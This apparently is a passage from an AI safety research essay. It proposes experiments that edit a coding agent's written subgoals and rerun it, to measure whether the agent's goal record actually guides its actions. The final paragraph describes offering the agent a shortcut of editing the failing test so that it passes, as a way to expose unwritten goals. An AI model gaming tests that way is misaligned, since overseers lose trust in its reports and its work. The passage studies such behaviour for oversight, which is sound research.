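Developers could test whether their agent follows its goal record by editing the record during real tasks. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes how to do this for written reasoning, by replacing one step and rerunning the agent from that point. Each change should have a known target answer, as in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), so that researchers can count how often the result switches to the target instead of just getting worse.

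Suppose an agent is fixing a failing login test and has written the subgoal "check the session timeout". The researchers would save the run at that point and change the entry to "check the password comparison". Both subgoals serve the same parent goal, so the agent has no good reason to reject the new one, and each leads to a different file. The researchers would run several versions many times:

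| Change | What the agent should do if it follows the record |
|---|---|
| None | Open the session code |
| Reword the subgoal without changing its meaning | Open the session code |
| Change only the subgoal | Open the password code |
| Change the subgoal and every earlier comment that supports the old one | Open the password code |
| Change only the earlier comments | Open the session code |

The unchanged runs are needed because the agent might sometimes open the password code anyway. If it does so in 10% of unchanged runs and 80% of runs with a new subgoal, the edit raises the rate by 70 percentage points. If the agent switches only when the earlier comments are changed too, it relies on its text but not on the goal record in particular. An agent that notices the edit, writes a different subgoal and then pursues that one should also count as following its record.

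The researchers would repeat the test soon after the agent writes a subgoal and again hundreds of calls later, on tasks of different lengths. This would show whether the record matters more when the agent needs to write. They would also edit higher-level goals. If the hierarchy guides the agent, these edits should change the subgoals the agent opens afterwards, just as changing disk 3's destination in the Tower of Hanoi changes where disk 1 has to go.

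Researchers would also need to look for goals that the agent hasn't written down. For example, they could leave the subgoal "fix the cause of the failure" unchanged but let the agent pass the test easily by editing the test itself. If the agent takes the shortcut while its record still shows the original subgoal, something other than the record is guiding it. Researchers can't try every possible shortcut, so this part of the experiment can reveal an unwritten goal but can't rule one out. Because training can change how a model uses its text, developers would have to repeat the whole experiment whenever they replaced the model.
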